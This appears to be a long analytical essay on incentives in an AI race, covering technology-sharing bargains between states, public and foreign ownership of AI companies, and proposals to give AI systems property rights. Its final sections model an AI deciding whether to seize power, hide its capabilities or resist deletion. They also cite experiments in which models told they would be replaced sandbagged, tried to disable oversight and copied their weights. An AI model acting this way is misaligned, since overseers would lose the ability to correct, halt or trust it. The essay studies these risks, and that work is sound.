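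Cash works here because ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would resume research however far behind it was. The leader therefore always has a reason to pay it not to, and the payments can continue indefinitely. Cash can also be paid in small instalments, which makes cheating less tempting than it is with transfers of knowledge. A leader that skips a payment saves 3, while one that withholds a discovery keeps a permanent advantage worth about 9.

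The leader has another reason to prefer cash. As the gap grows, an unexpected event is less likely to tempt the laggard back into the race. This benefits only the leader, because it means the laggard is losing bargaining power.

### Cheating in secret

Up to this point each side can see everything the other does. Stafford and Trager drop this assumption for one side at a time.

In the first variant, the laggard can do research in secret. If it is lucky it may overtake the leader, and if not it still receives the leader's discoveries. But making much use of a secret discovery would expose it, as would an accident. For some values of the parameters, the laggard does better by cheating, so the leader foresees this and shares nothing. For other values, the laggard stays honest although nobody can check on it, because the decisive technology is probably many periods away or because accidents are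 very likely or damaging. Even a laggard that could never be caught might hold back, because it would have to pay for its own research and gets the leader's ordinary discoveries either way.

They add that large-scale cheating would probably be visible, since the laggard would have to hire people and buy equipment. This is less reassuring if AI systems can do the research, because a secret project would then need few new staff, though it would still need a great deal of computing power.

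In the second variant, the laggard cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so it cannot demand one in return. Instead, the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals, and the deal ends if it misses a date. But an honest leader may run out of discoveries to share. Suppose the leader is 2 ahead, has a 40% chance of a discovery each period and owes one every third period. There is about a 1% chance that it finds nothing for nine periods, in which case it gives away its whole lead by the sixth period and has nothing to give in the ninth. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so it goes back to racing. Deals like this can still hold if discoveries are moderately valuable and moderately frequent, and if each has a low chance of being decisive.

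Stafford and Trager never test a bargain in which both sides can hide at once, though two rival intelligence services would likely face that situation.

### When shared knowledge speeds up the laggard

In Stafford and Trager's model, a state's chance of making a discovery stays the same however much it knows. A laggard that receives ten discoveries does not make the next one any faster. This assumption is convenient for a trade in knowledge, but it is doubtful for AI because better AI systems can help build their successors.

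*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of the leader's ideas. With illustrative numbers, a follower six months behind gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If it had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. The leader would then have much less time to respond to secret research, and deterring such research would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

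Faster progress also shortens the time that a given lead represents. If the leader makes a discovery every six months, a lead of two discoveries puts it a year ahead. If AI speeds up research until a discovery takes one month, the same lead puts it only two months ahead. A bargain that keeps the gap at two discoveries would therefore let the laggard get closer in time, perhaps just as the decisive technology came within reach.

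The leader could limit the danger by choosing carefully what to share. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses sharing AI safety methods, which would also signal that a state did not want a race. It compares this to sharing action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union. Safety knowledge might speed up the laggard less than other research, but it would therefore also do less to preserve the threat of racing.

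Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposed agreement between the United States and China, would share much more. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries would publish how their most advanced systems are built and trained, and companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability. In Stafford and Trager's example, such a small gap would tempt whoever is behind to race. Plan A tries to remove that temptation by other means, including destroying new computing power if the deal breaks down.

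Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China would be attracted by access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. This is a political version of the problem in the table, in that terms that satisfy one side can drive the other away.

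### More than two parties, and an unknown gap

The model has only two states. With three, a leader that traded technology for one laggard's restraint would still have to worry about the other, and the first laggard might pass the technology on. The leader might need a different bargain with each, since a gap that suits one may be too small or too large for the other. In the model of three competing labs described earlier, Gan finds that rivals may respond to one lab's restraint by speeding up. They slow down instead if the prize is large enough, and the prize has to be larger when there are more labs.

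Even two states might not know how far apart they are. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could avoid measuring individual discoveries by handing over all its research up to a certain date. The two sides would still have to learn enough about the gap to judge whether a deal was worthwhile, and that could be dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that states compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. They also find that public information is safer on balance than private information, unless a small lead makes victory very likely. In that case, inspections meant to prepare a deal could set off the race.

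### Access to a model without the knowledge behind it

A leader that fears strengthening its rival might prefer to let the rival use an AI system over the internet. Stafford and Trager mention this option in a footnote but do not model it.

Their reasoning about cash suggests that a laggard that would eventually give up racing has the same reason to reject access as to reject a stream of payments. Access lets the laggard use the leader's discoveries without learning how to make them, so its own research stays where it was. Suppose the laggard in the example starts 2 discoveries behind and the leader then makes 3 more. If the leader has shared knowledge, the gap is still 2 and the laggard has a 24% chance of winning a race. If the leader has shared only access, the gap is 5 and the laggard's chance is about 8%. The leader can withdraw access at any time, and it has less to fear from doing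 so as the gap grows.

Access to the leader's system could preserve more of the laggard's threat if the laggard were allowed to use the system for its own AI research, or learned how to copy it. But the leader could cut off access just when the laggard needed it to race, and would have strong reasons to forbid such uses from the start.

Proposals to share AI with rivals differ considerably in how well they would preserve a laggard's threat to race. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could give competitor states narrow AI models that are mainly useful for defence, in return for credible promises to stop certain dangerous work. This is partly meant to secure the American lead, so the laggard's threat would probably weaken over time. But defensive tools might also make losing less frightening, which would give the laggard less reason to race. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic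 frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI*, proposes giving access to advanced AI chips to countries that join a set of international institutions. If the chips were in a member's own data centres, it could keep using them after a quarrel, so they would preserve its threat much as knowledge does. If the member only rented time on chips in another country, their owner could cut off its access.

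## Giving the public and other countries a stake in AI companies

A country that is behind in AI and accepts payments or access to AI from the leader depends on the leader to keep providing them. If it instead owns shares in the leader's AI companies, part of the profit belongs to it, and it does not have to rely on the leader's generosity later. Courts also have long experience of protecting shareholders. Several proposals would therefore spread ownership of AI companies among the public, or around the world, before anyone knows which company will win.

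Shares pay their holders dividends, and most also carry votes, which can give holders power. The proposals differ in how much income and power they would transfer, and to whom.

### Open Global Investment

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes the plan that would extend ownership furthest abroad. Private companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, and people and governments everywhere could buy shares in those companies. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it.

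Bostrom thinks the present situation is already a rough version of this. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet or Meta, and Anthropic's offering in November moved it in the same direction. Some of the investment is foreign. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, took part in an earlier $65 billion funding round for Anthropic, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

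In the most detailed example, a single American company would sell three classes of share. Each share would pay the same profit but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI could buy the other two classes, and founders might receive some of the 1,000-vote shares. No country could own more than a high limit, such as 20%.

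These numbers are only illustrations, but they would almost completely separate profit from control. If 90% of the shares were in the first class, 9% in the second and 1% in the third, the holders of the 1% would have about 85% of the votes.

The host government would keep most of its usual powers. It could ban an unsafe product, halt development until the company met safety standards, or insist on vetting staff. Other governments could vote their shares, regulate what the company sold in their territory, and put diplomatic pressure on the host.

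Foreign investors also need reason to believe that the host country won't take their shares once the company becomes enormously valuable. Bostrom suggests public promises, treaties, foreign holding companies, and placing data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the host broke its word. Rich and powerful people in the host country would also own shares and have their own reasons to oppose confiscation.

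A more drastic option is a remote off switch. Suppose nine countries each hold a digital key, and the company's data centres run only while at least four of them keep sending a signal. Any six could then shut the data centres down by stopping their signals, but no country could do so alone. This arrangement would share power among the countries, and a host country that expected to need its AI in a war would have good reason to refuse.

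### Why a rival might still race

Bostrom expects foreign shareholders to have less reason to race against the company or sabotage it, because they would profit from its success and have some say in its decisions. He writes that shares are not enough at present to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

The seizure condition helps explain why. Suppose a rival state has a 0.4 chance of winning a prize worth 100, at a cost of 5, and owns 20% of the leading company. If it holds back, its shares are worth 20. If it races and loses, it still owns them, so the stake also makes losing less bad. Racing is then worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 − 5 = 47, which is more than holding back. A 20% stake would deter this rival only if its chance of winning were about 6% or less.

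The stake would work better if the rival forfeited it by racing. The rival would then do better by holding back unless its chance of winning exceeded 25%. But a host that can cancel a rival's shares for racing can also invent a violation as an excuse to cancel them, which lowers t, the chance that the rival will ever be paid. The legal protections that make the shares trustworthy also make them less useful as a deterrent. A treaty could let a neutral court decide when a state had forfeited its shares, but the court would need a way to detect a secret AI programme.

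Owning shares gives a rival more reason to hold back when it fears disaster. Suppose racing might end in a catastrophe that leaves everyone with nothing, while holding back is safe. Without shares, the rival with a 0.4 chance of winning holds back only if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 87.5% or more. With a 20% stake that it keeps in any outcome short of catastrophe, it holds back at about 52%, because a catastrophe would also wipe out its stake. Bostrom similarly suggests that even great powers might step back and rely on a shared project if racing became overwhelmingly dangerous.

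Owning shares in an AI company gives a state a direct reason not to sabotage it. If the state destroys the company's data centres, it loses some of its own wealth at once, and no treaty or court is needed to impose the penalty. It might still attack if it feared the company's technology more than it valued the shares.

That fear is the most serious weakness Bostrom acknowledges. The host might refuse to sell its best AI systems abroad because they have military uses, so a rival could keep its own programme even if it fully trusted the host to respect its property. If money and goods make up only 30 of the 100 at stake and command makes up the rest, a 20% share of the money is worth 6 of the 100.

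Another weakness is that the host government would collect most of the tax on the company's profits, so other countries might prefer something like Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member states held shares and votes. Some might also find an organisation of governments more legitimate than an American company. Listing on a stock exchange could force the company to disclose plans that would help its competitors. If AI advances faster than regulators can write rules, the host government would have to work very closely with the company, which foreign shareholders might see as a step towards nationalisation. Bostrom intends the model only for the period before full superintelligence, and prefers it to the alternatives mainly because he thinks governments and companies might accept it.

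### When rival companies have the same owners

Wide ownership could ease a race between companies more than one between states. An investor who doesn't know which company will win can buy shares in all of them, as Bostrom notes, and then has little reason to care which one does.

In the earlier example of two labs, a lab that raced alone got 4 and its rival got 0. If each lab's owners held half of both labs, each group would get 2 in that case. Each would get 3 if both labs held back and 1 if both raced. These are the same payoffs as when a lone racer had to hand over half, but no side payment would be needed because the shares would divide the winnings automatically.

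This works only if managers act in those investors' interests. A founder with special voting shares in one lab and no stake in the other would still gain from racing. Joint owners who told competing companies to slow down might also break competition law, even if their reason was safety.

### Where public funds fit

Most people own few shares or none, so other proposals would have a government or company hold them on the public's behalf. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a newsletter article from the research group Epoch AI, arrange such proposals by how much control they give citizens over capital, the machines and companies that produce income:

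- **Philanthropy.** The owners of the machines choose to give some of their income away.
- **Universal basic income.** The government pays everyone cash, and citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians who tax and regulate them.
- **A sovereign wealth fund.** The government owns shares, distributes the dividends and can vote as a shareholder.
- **Universal basic capital.** Citizens own the shares themselves, receive the dividends directly and may be able to vote.
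- **Universal basic capital with kill switches.** Citizens also get devices that can direct, shut down or even destroy some of the equipment.

Trammell and Ho add that these categories are not always distinct. A democratic fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of small shareholders who never coordinated.

One argument for the later entries in the list is that people may lose bargaining power when machines do most of the work. Workers can strike today, but people living on government payments would have to rely on the state to keep paying them. Trammell and Ho reply that rich countries already support many people who do not work, especially the elderly, and would not necessarily stop.

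Shares may also bring in money when taxes do not. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) find that a tax on human consumption may become inadequate if autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources. A fund that owns shares in a company still receives dividends if the company moves abroad.

On this scale, the windfall clause is contractually binding philanthropy. Under Open Global Investment, people would own shares themselves, as they would under universal basic capital, but they would have to buy them.

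### Three funds proposed in 2026

OpenAI suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April. The Next Web (2026) reported that the government would manage the fund, AI companies would supply some of the initial money, and the returns would go directly to American citizens. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and in the wider economy. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and the company asked others to improve or challenge them. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated a 5% stake in each leading AI company.

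Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more demanding plan on 18 June. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require every company with more than $200 million a year in AI-related sales to give a public fund half of its shares. AI-related sales include those from data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics as well as AI models. Each company would issue new shares to the fund, so an investor who had owned 10% of the company would be left with 5%. Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days. A company that gave the fund too few shares would have to bring the fund's holding up to 60%.

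The fund would receive half of each class of share, so founders could not keep control through shares with extra votes. The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by Congress, and the commission would cast the fund's votes and appoint directors. Those directors could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without being sued for it.

Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimates that 5% of the fund's value could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. But the bill doesn't guarantee these payments. Congress would have to approve any spending, up to about 5% of the fund each year, and could use the money for direct payments or for services such as health care and housing. The bill also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, so the cash would have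 to come largely from dividends. 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion a year, which is a lot to expect from companies that are spending heavily on data centres.

The bill is in committee, according to BillTrack50's page on the act (2026), and Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes it as unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, has warned that it could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026).

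Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund on 18 October and would put 5% of its shares into it if stockholders approved. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation of November's offering. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* reports that the money could go to charities, to particular groups of people or to work on AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic says that about 20% of its shares will serve public purposes, counting the co-founders' personal pledges and a scheme to match employees' donations, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'*.

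The board could add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed in October. The fund's potential size depends on how those rises are counted. If the company's value grew tenfold and each step had to be 50% above the previous one, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15%. If each step were half of the original baseline, there would be eighteen steps and the fund could reach 41%. In either case, the board could decline to add anything.

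| Proposal | Who votes the shares | Are foreigners included? | Who could weaken or remove the stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Global Investment | Shareholders, with more votes for some classes | Yes, if they can afford shares | The host government |
| OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund | The national fund, if its shares carry votes | No, the returns go to Americans | Congress |
| Sanders's bill | A public commission with half the votes | No, the payments go to Americans | Congress, which must approve each payout |
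| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | No outside body, as Anthropic would own the fund | Possibly, as recipients are undecided | Anthropic's board |

### Whose incentives the funds would change

None of the three funds would give a losing company part of the winner's profits. Under Sanders's bill, private owners would keep half of their company's earnings whether or not it raced. In the two-lab example, they would get 2 instead of 4 if only their lab raced, and 1.5 instead of 3 if both labs held back. If the other lab raced, they would get 0.5 by racing too and nothing by holding back. So each lab would still race. A 5% donation to Anthropic's fund or a national one would change even less. Like the windfall clause, it could weaken the incentive to race only to the extent that the owners cared where the money went.

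The voting rights in Sanders's bill could matter more than the dividends. The commission would own half of both labs, so its payoff would be 3 if both held back, 2 if one raced and 1 if both did. It would have a clear interest in restraint and enough votes in each company to block decisions. But the bill forbids it from voting in ways that have "the effect of coordinating" the conduct of competing companies. It could press for caution at one company at a time, but using its votes to slow both down together might be illegal. An exception for safety would make the fund much more useful in a race, but it would also let the government restrain competition.

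Foreign governments would gain nothing from the American funds and could lose from Sanders's. If a rival state already held 20% of the leading company, the new shares would reduce its stake to 10%. In the version where the state forfeits its shares if it races, the smaller stake would deter it only if its chance of winning were 15% or less, rather than 25% or less. Such a large, special levy on AI companies also resembles the punitive taxes that Bostrom wants the host to renounce. Ordinary taxes are compatible with his model, and a comment on the LessWrong post *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* suggests that even much higher taxes on the largest fortunes would be compatible with it if the rates stayed well below 100%.

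A public fund might do more to discourage the host government from seizing the company. Suppose the company is worth 100, and nationalising it would certainly succeed but would destroy 60 of that value through lawsuits, lost investment and departing staff. A government with a 5% stake would gain from seizing the company, because it would end up with 40 instead of 5. A government that already owned half would lose, because its stake was worth 50. This assumes that leaders want revenue for the state. A public dividend would do little to satisfy a president who wanted personal control of the AI systems.

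### What Alaska and Norway do with oil money

Supporters of these funds often mention Alaska and Norway, which both put oil revenue into public investment funds. Alaska pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway uses its fund to support public services. Trammell and Ho use this difference to distinguish cash payments from universal basic services. Alaska's Permanent Fund holds more than $89 billion, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

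Alaska shows that a public fund can pay people directly for decades, though the payments can vary widely. The findings in Sanders's bill list a dividend of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The fund holds about $120,000 for each of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents, so the latest payment was less than 1% of each person's notional share. State politicians decide how much to pay and how much to spend on other things. Sanders's fund would hold only about $20,000 per American, so a $1,000 payment would be about 5% of each person's notional share.

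The comparison with AI is also weaker because Alaska and Norway had rights over the oil before companies extracted it, whereas AI companies already have owners. Sanders's bill tries to address this by calling AI a public resource built on humanity's books, art and code. That may justify a public claim, but existing shareholders would still lose half of their holdings and could challenge this in court. An AI company might also try to leave the country, which an oil field cannot do, and the bill includes rules to stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving their headquarters.

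Both oil funds also hold many other investments, so a fall in the oil price does not ruin them. Sanders's fund would start with only AI-related companies, so its value would fall if AI disappointed. OpenAI's version is closer to the oil funds because it would also buy shares in the wider economy. AI also differs from oil in a way that matters most in a race, because a company that develops AI faster might gain the means to overthrow the government that taxes it, while an oil company that pumps faster does not.

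### Would a government with shares want to go faster?

A government that owns shares in AI companies profits when they grow, which could make it a worse regulator. If voters received payments from a fund holding those shares, they might object to any safety rule that threatened the payments. A $1,000 payment based on the fund's value would fall to about $500 if share prices halved.

Hale (2026), in *'It would make 'em rich'*, says President Trump has shown interest in a federal stake in AI companies as a way to make the American people rich, while opposing regulation of AI. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want the government as a shareholder partly to protect themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making money.

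Sanders's bill contains some safeguards. Commissioners could not own AI shares, the fund could not bail out a failing AI company, and its directors would have a legal duty to promote safety as well as financial health. A fund that owned a bit of everything would also lose money if one reckless company damaged the rest of the economy. Governments already have strong reasons to want fast AI progress, including tax revenue and military strength, so a small stake might not change their behaviour much, but a half share in the whole industry could.

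American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* argues that Sanders's plan would slow innovation. People worried about a race might welcome a slowdown everywhere, but slowing only American companies could give foreign competitors that are behind a better chance of winning, and so more reason to race.

### Owners who cannot restrain a company, and people who own nothing

A dividend does not stop the people who run an AI system from misusing it. If an executive secretly had the company's newest model working for a small faction, millions of shareholders might not find out until it was too late. Sanders's bill has an advantage over a fund that only passes on money, because public directors could ask questions and demand audits. But directors meet only occasionally, and a faction with sole access to a powerful system could act between meetings.

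Kill switches would give owners a more direct check. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed system could seriously endanger critical infrastructure. They include it because it shows how much more control owners could have than ordinary shareholders do. A later section considers whether control rights over AI systems could bind a winner.

Open Global Investment also leaves out people who cannot afford shares. Bostrom replies that a nationalised American project would exclude even more people, about 96% of the world's population. He compares the two with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 for perfect equality to nearly 1 when one person owns everything. The figure is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership around the world, and about 0.96 for a project that only Americans owned, in equal shares.

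This is a fair point against nationalisation, but it doesn't help the poorest people. A poor American would own as much of the national project as a rich one, but might own nothing under open investment. A poor Kenyan might own nothing under either. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and pension funds could buy shares for people without savings, and that taxes on profits could pay for public services. But the governments of poor countries have the least money to buy shares, and taxes would spread the gains only if a later government chose to spend them that way.

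Giving the shares away would avoid this problem. When Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public" and promised one share in his company SpaceX to every child in America, The National reported. At that week's share price, the gift would be worth about $10.7 billion, or $146 per child.

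## Giving AI systems a stake

The ownership proposals above give shares to people, or to institutions acting for people. Some researchers would also let AI systems own property, because a system with its own aims might seize power too. The system would not have to be conscious, only to act as if it were pursuing a goal its developers did not intend.

A system with nothing to lose has a reason to seize power even if it will probably fail. Suppose, as before, that the prize is worth 100 and that an attempt means giving up 5 whether or not it succeeds. Suppose also that the developer will delete the system on discovering its unwanted goal. Holding back is then worth nothing to the system, so even a 10% chance of success makes an attempt worth 5. A share worth 5 would remove the reason to try, if the system trusted that it would receive it. A system with a 90% chance would need a share worth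 85, so a small share is enough only while AI systems are weak.

### Why protection from deletion is not enough

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, treat humans and AI systems as two players in a game, each of which can attack or hold back. Humans attack by shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI system attacks by permanently stopping humans from pursuing their own goals. Today an AI system is its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it at any time, and the police and courts would support the owner if the system resisted.

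The table gives the payoffs to humans first and AI systems second, under three sets of legal rights:

| Humans | AI systems | No rights | Protection from deletion | Right to trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| attack or exploit | attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 1,000 |
| attack or exploit | hold back | 5,000 and 0 | 3,500 and 1,500 | 5,000 and 0 |
| hold back | attack | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 | 0 and 5,000 |
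| hold back | hold back | 3,000 and 3,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 | over 5,000 each |

If an AI system has no rights, humans and the system face a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. Threatening the system with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to delete it.

A law against deleting or reprogramming AI systems would keep the peace only for certain payoffs. Humans would then exploit the system by making it work mostly for them, and it would do better to obey (1,500) than to fight (1,000). But if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to leave the system more than 1,000 and still keep more than 3,000 for themselves, and there is not enough to do both. The law is also hard to trust, because everything it gives the system comes out of what humans could otherwise take, so they always have a reason to repeal it.

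A contract not to attack would be no better. If one side broke it and won, no court would remain to enforce it, or the injured party might no longer exist.

### Why repeated trade might work

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. For example, a system could produce a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it liked. A court can enforce a bargain of that size, and both sides gain from it. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. This gives humans a self-interested reason to leave the system's rights in place.

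This result depends on the AI system being patient. If a system values each trade 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 / 0.001 = 3,000, which is less than attacking is worth. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but at this rate no number of trades is enough. For trading to be worth more than attacking, the discount has to be below 0.06% per trade, which is about 20% a year with one trade a day but only about 3% with one a week. A 0.1% chance, at each trade, that humans will cancel the system's rights has the same effect as a 0.1% discount.

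Trade must also have no known end. In a known final round, attacking (5,000) would beat trading (3), so the deal would unravel back to the first day, as cash payments do in Stafford and Trager's model.

Even if trade is valuable enough to make peace an equilibrium, both sides attacking remains one too, because neither wants to be the only one holding back. If a lifetime of trade is worth 6,000, a system should hold back only if it thinks humans are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 20,000, a chance of just over 6% is enough. A follow-up analysis, *From Conflict to Coexistence*, finds that with moderate economic integration, an AI system is still better off attacking, whatever humans do. Only deep integration makes peace an equilibrium, and even then each side must trust the other.

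Letting AI systems own property is a way to share benefits with them, but a system that grows rich enough could buy power. Salib and Goldstein would therefore not give AI systems rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, since all three could upset the balance that makes trade worthwhile.

### Could property protect people who have nothing to sell?

Trade keeps the peace only while people have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein think people could still have something to offer long after AI systems surpass them at every task. For example, a system whose only goal is to find prime numbers might be short of computer chips. Any chip it used to control a repair robot would be one it couldn't use to search for primes, so it might do better to pay people to maintain its machines, even if it could do the work more efficiently itself. But if it were short of energy,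 which people also need, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

Another argument does not depend on people being useful. In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AI systems that owned property would come to rely on the whole property system, and would not kill or rob people because doing so would undermine rules that were extremely valuable to them.

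This works if each AI system fears that it could be the next victim. But AI systems might agree to rob only humans. Workers may defend pensions because they expect to grow old, but an AI system doesn't expect to become human. Wider economic damage may also fail to prevent seizures. Salib and Goldstein describe how the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to trade with Portugal, so the damage spread as Assadi's argument predicts, but this did not stop the seizures.

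### When AI systems no longer need people

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues that trade will stop protecting people as AI systems become more independent. In the paper's model, people and an AI system divide a fixed stock of resources. People need some of it to keep working and to maintain the infrastructure the system uses. Without their help, the system produces only a fraction of what it otherwise could, and this fraction measures its independence.

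Suppose AI has made resources three times as productive when people use them, so that people need only a third of them to live as well as they did before AI. If an AI system leaves them that third and has their help, it gets two thirds of its maximum output. A system that could produce only half of the maximum alone is better off with this deal, but one that could produce 80% alone is better off without people. Only the share it can produce alone matters, because a system a thousand times as capable would produce a thousand times as much in both cases.

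Even a system that needs people may pay them badly. If failing to reach a deal would leave people with half of what they had before AI, a system with nearly all the bargaining power could push them down to about that level, unless they needed more to keep working. Salib and Goldstein compare trade with war, whereas Mohseni compares it with life before AI. A peaceful deal could be better than war and still leave people much poorer than they were before AI.

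People also have some leverage if they can harm the system. Salib and Goldstein mention an automatic device that would destroy resources after an AI takeover. In Mohseni's example, people facing a fully independent system that doesn't care about them can keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy more than a third of what it can produce. Mohseni assumes such destruction becomes harder as AI systems grow more capable.

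In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) is more hopeful, arguing that a system that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this if the system can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But a system that always wants more land, energy and materials would compete with people for them, even without a war.

### How much a system would have to care

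Once a system is fully independent and people cannot harm it, they keep their old standard of living only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures this with a number called alignment, which is the weight the system gives to human welfare. At 0 it cares only about its own goal, and at 1 only about people. If the system has all the bargaining power, its alignment must exceed

k / (k + m)

where k is what the system produces for its own goal from one unit of resources, and m is what a little more would be worth to people, per unit, at the share that restores their old standard of living. In the example above m is about 1.1. The required alignment is then 0.90 if k is 10 and 0.999 if k is 1,000. These figures depend on the units in which Mohseni measures each side's welfare, but the required alignment approaches 1 in any fixed units if k keeps growing relative to m. If AI makes resources more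 valuable to people just as quickly, or if the system's goal can be satisfied, the requirement stops short of 1.

A caring system could also lose out to copies or variants that care less. Suppose caring systems leave a third of their resources to people, while uncaring ones leave nothing. If inspectors catch half of the uncaring systems and take half of their resources, uncaring systems lose a quarter of their resources on average, which is less than the third that caring systems give up. If systems with more resources multiply faster, the uncaring ones will spread. A bargain with one AI system therefore does little good unless it also covers the system's copies and successors.

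### Halting while it is still possible

People who expect a bad deal with AI systems later may stop AI development while they still can. In Mohseni's model, they first make a deal with a system that still needs them. They can then halt development and keep that deal, or continue and bargain again with a more capable and independent system. They halt if the second deal would be worse for them, even when another division of the gains would leave both sides better off.

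This is the commitment problem, because the system cannot promise today how it will treat people once it is stronger. In one numerical example, Mohseni varies the later system's independence and bargaining power. When alignment is 0, people halt in 65% of cases although both sides could have gained from continuing. At an alignment of 0.8 this rises to 86%, because a partly aligned system gives people such a good first deal that they have more to lose by continuing. These halts disappear only when alignment is close to 1.

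They would also disappear if the system could bind itself in advance to a fair later share. Mohseni recommends building such a commitment device while people can still halt development. Its terms would have to be negotiated, and a system at risk of being halted has a reason to accept terms that favour people. A later system would have more bargaining power and might find a way round the enforcement. Salib and Goldstein's legal rights could form part of such a device, but Mohseni objects that courts protect people only while they can penalise the system heavily enough. After that, either another AI system would have to enforce the commitment or the constraint would have to be built into the system itself, and both options raise the question of alignment again.

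### Paying a system to reveal what it can do

The threat of a halt gives capable AI systems a reason to hide their abilities. In another of Mohseni's models, people would halt a system if they knew it was highly capable. Both aligned and misaligned systems then pretend to be weaker, so hiding is not a sign of bad intentions.

A payment could make honesty worthwhile for an AI system. Suppose a system cares only about its own goal and values continuing to run at 100. It loses 10 by hiding that goal, whether or not it is caught, and tests catch half of all attempts. Hiding is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40, while honesty is worth nothing because people will halt the system. A payment of more than 40 would make honesty the better choice, if the system were sure of receiving it. If tests caught 80% of attempts, more than 10 would be enough. Both amounts would double if the system saw only an even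 chance of being paid.

People could reward the system by devoting computing power to its goal after halting it. The prime-finding system, for example, might reveal its abilities if people agreed to run a simple prime-finding program for years afterwards. Rewarding a system for admitting unwanted goals is harder, because it could invent a confession to collect the reward. People would have to reward only information they could check.

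Trust is harder to establish here than in ordinary trade. A system that is still working can stop if its employer stops paying, but one that has revealed its secret and been halted has nothing left to withhold and cannot go to court. A developer could hand the payment to an independent trustee beforehand, and the law could let the trustee sue on the system's behalf. Even then, the developer controls much of what the system sees and often tests it with invented situations, so a genuine offer might look like another test. Under present law, the owner could also take back anything the system earned.

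### Aims, patience and the need for people

Salib and Goldstein assume that an AI system has a goal that conflicts with human goals and that owning property can help it achieve. Some evidence for the conflict comes from experiments they cite, in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that systems with other goals would replace them. Some versions responded by making subtle mistakes on purpose, trying to disable oversight or copying what they took to be their own weights to another server. The experiments show that AI systems sometimes protect a goal under test conditions, but they don't show whether owning property would have changed the systems' behavior. Mohseni's claim that alignment must be almost perfect needs a stronger assumption, that the system always wants more, because a system with modest aims might be easy to satisfy.

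In Salib and Goldstein's paper, patience makes an AI system peaceful because a patient system values future trade more. But Mohseni counts patience as a source of bargaining power, so a patient system may keep the peace and still leave people with very little. Both papers assume a level of patience rather than measure it.

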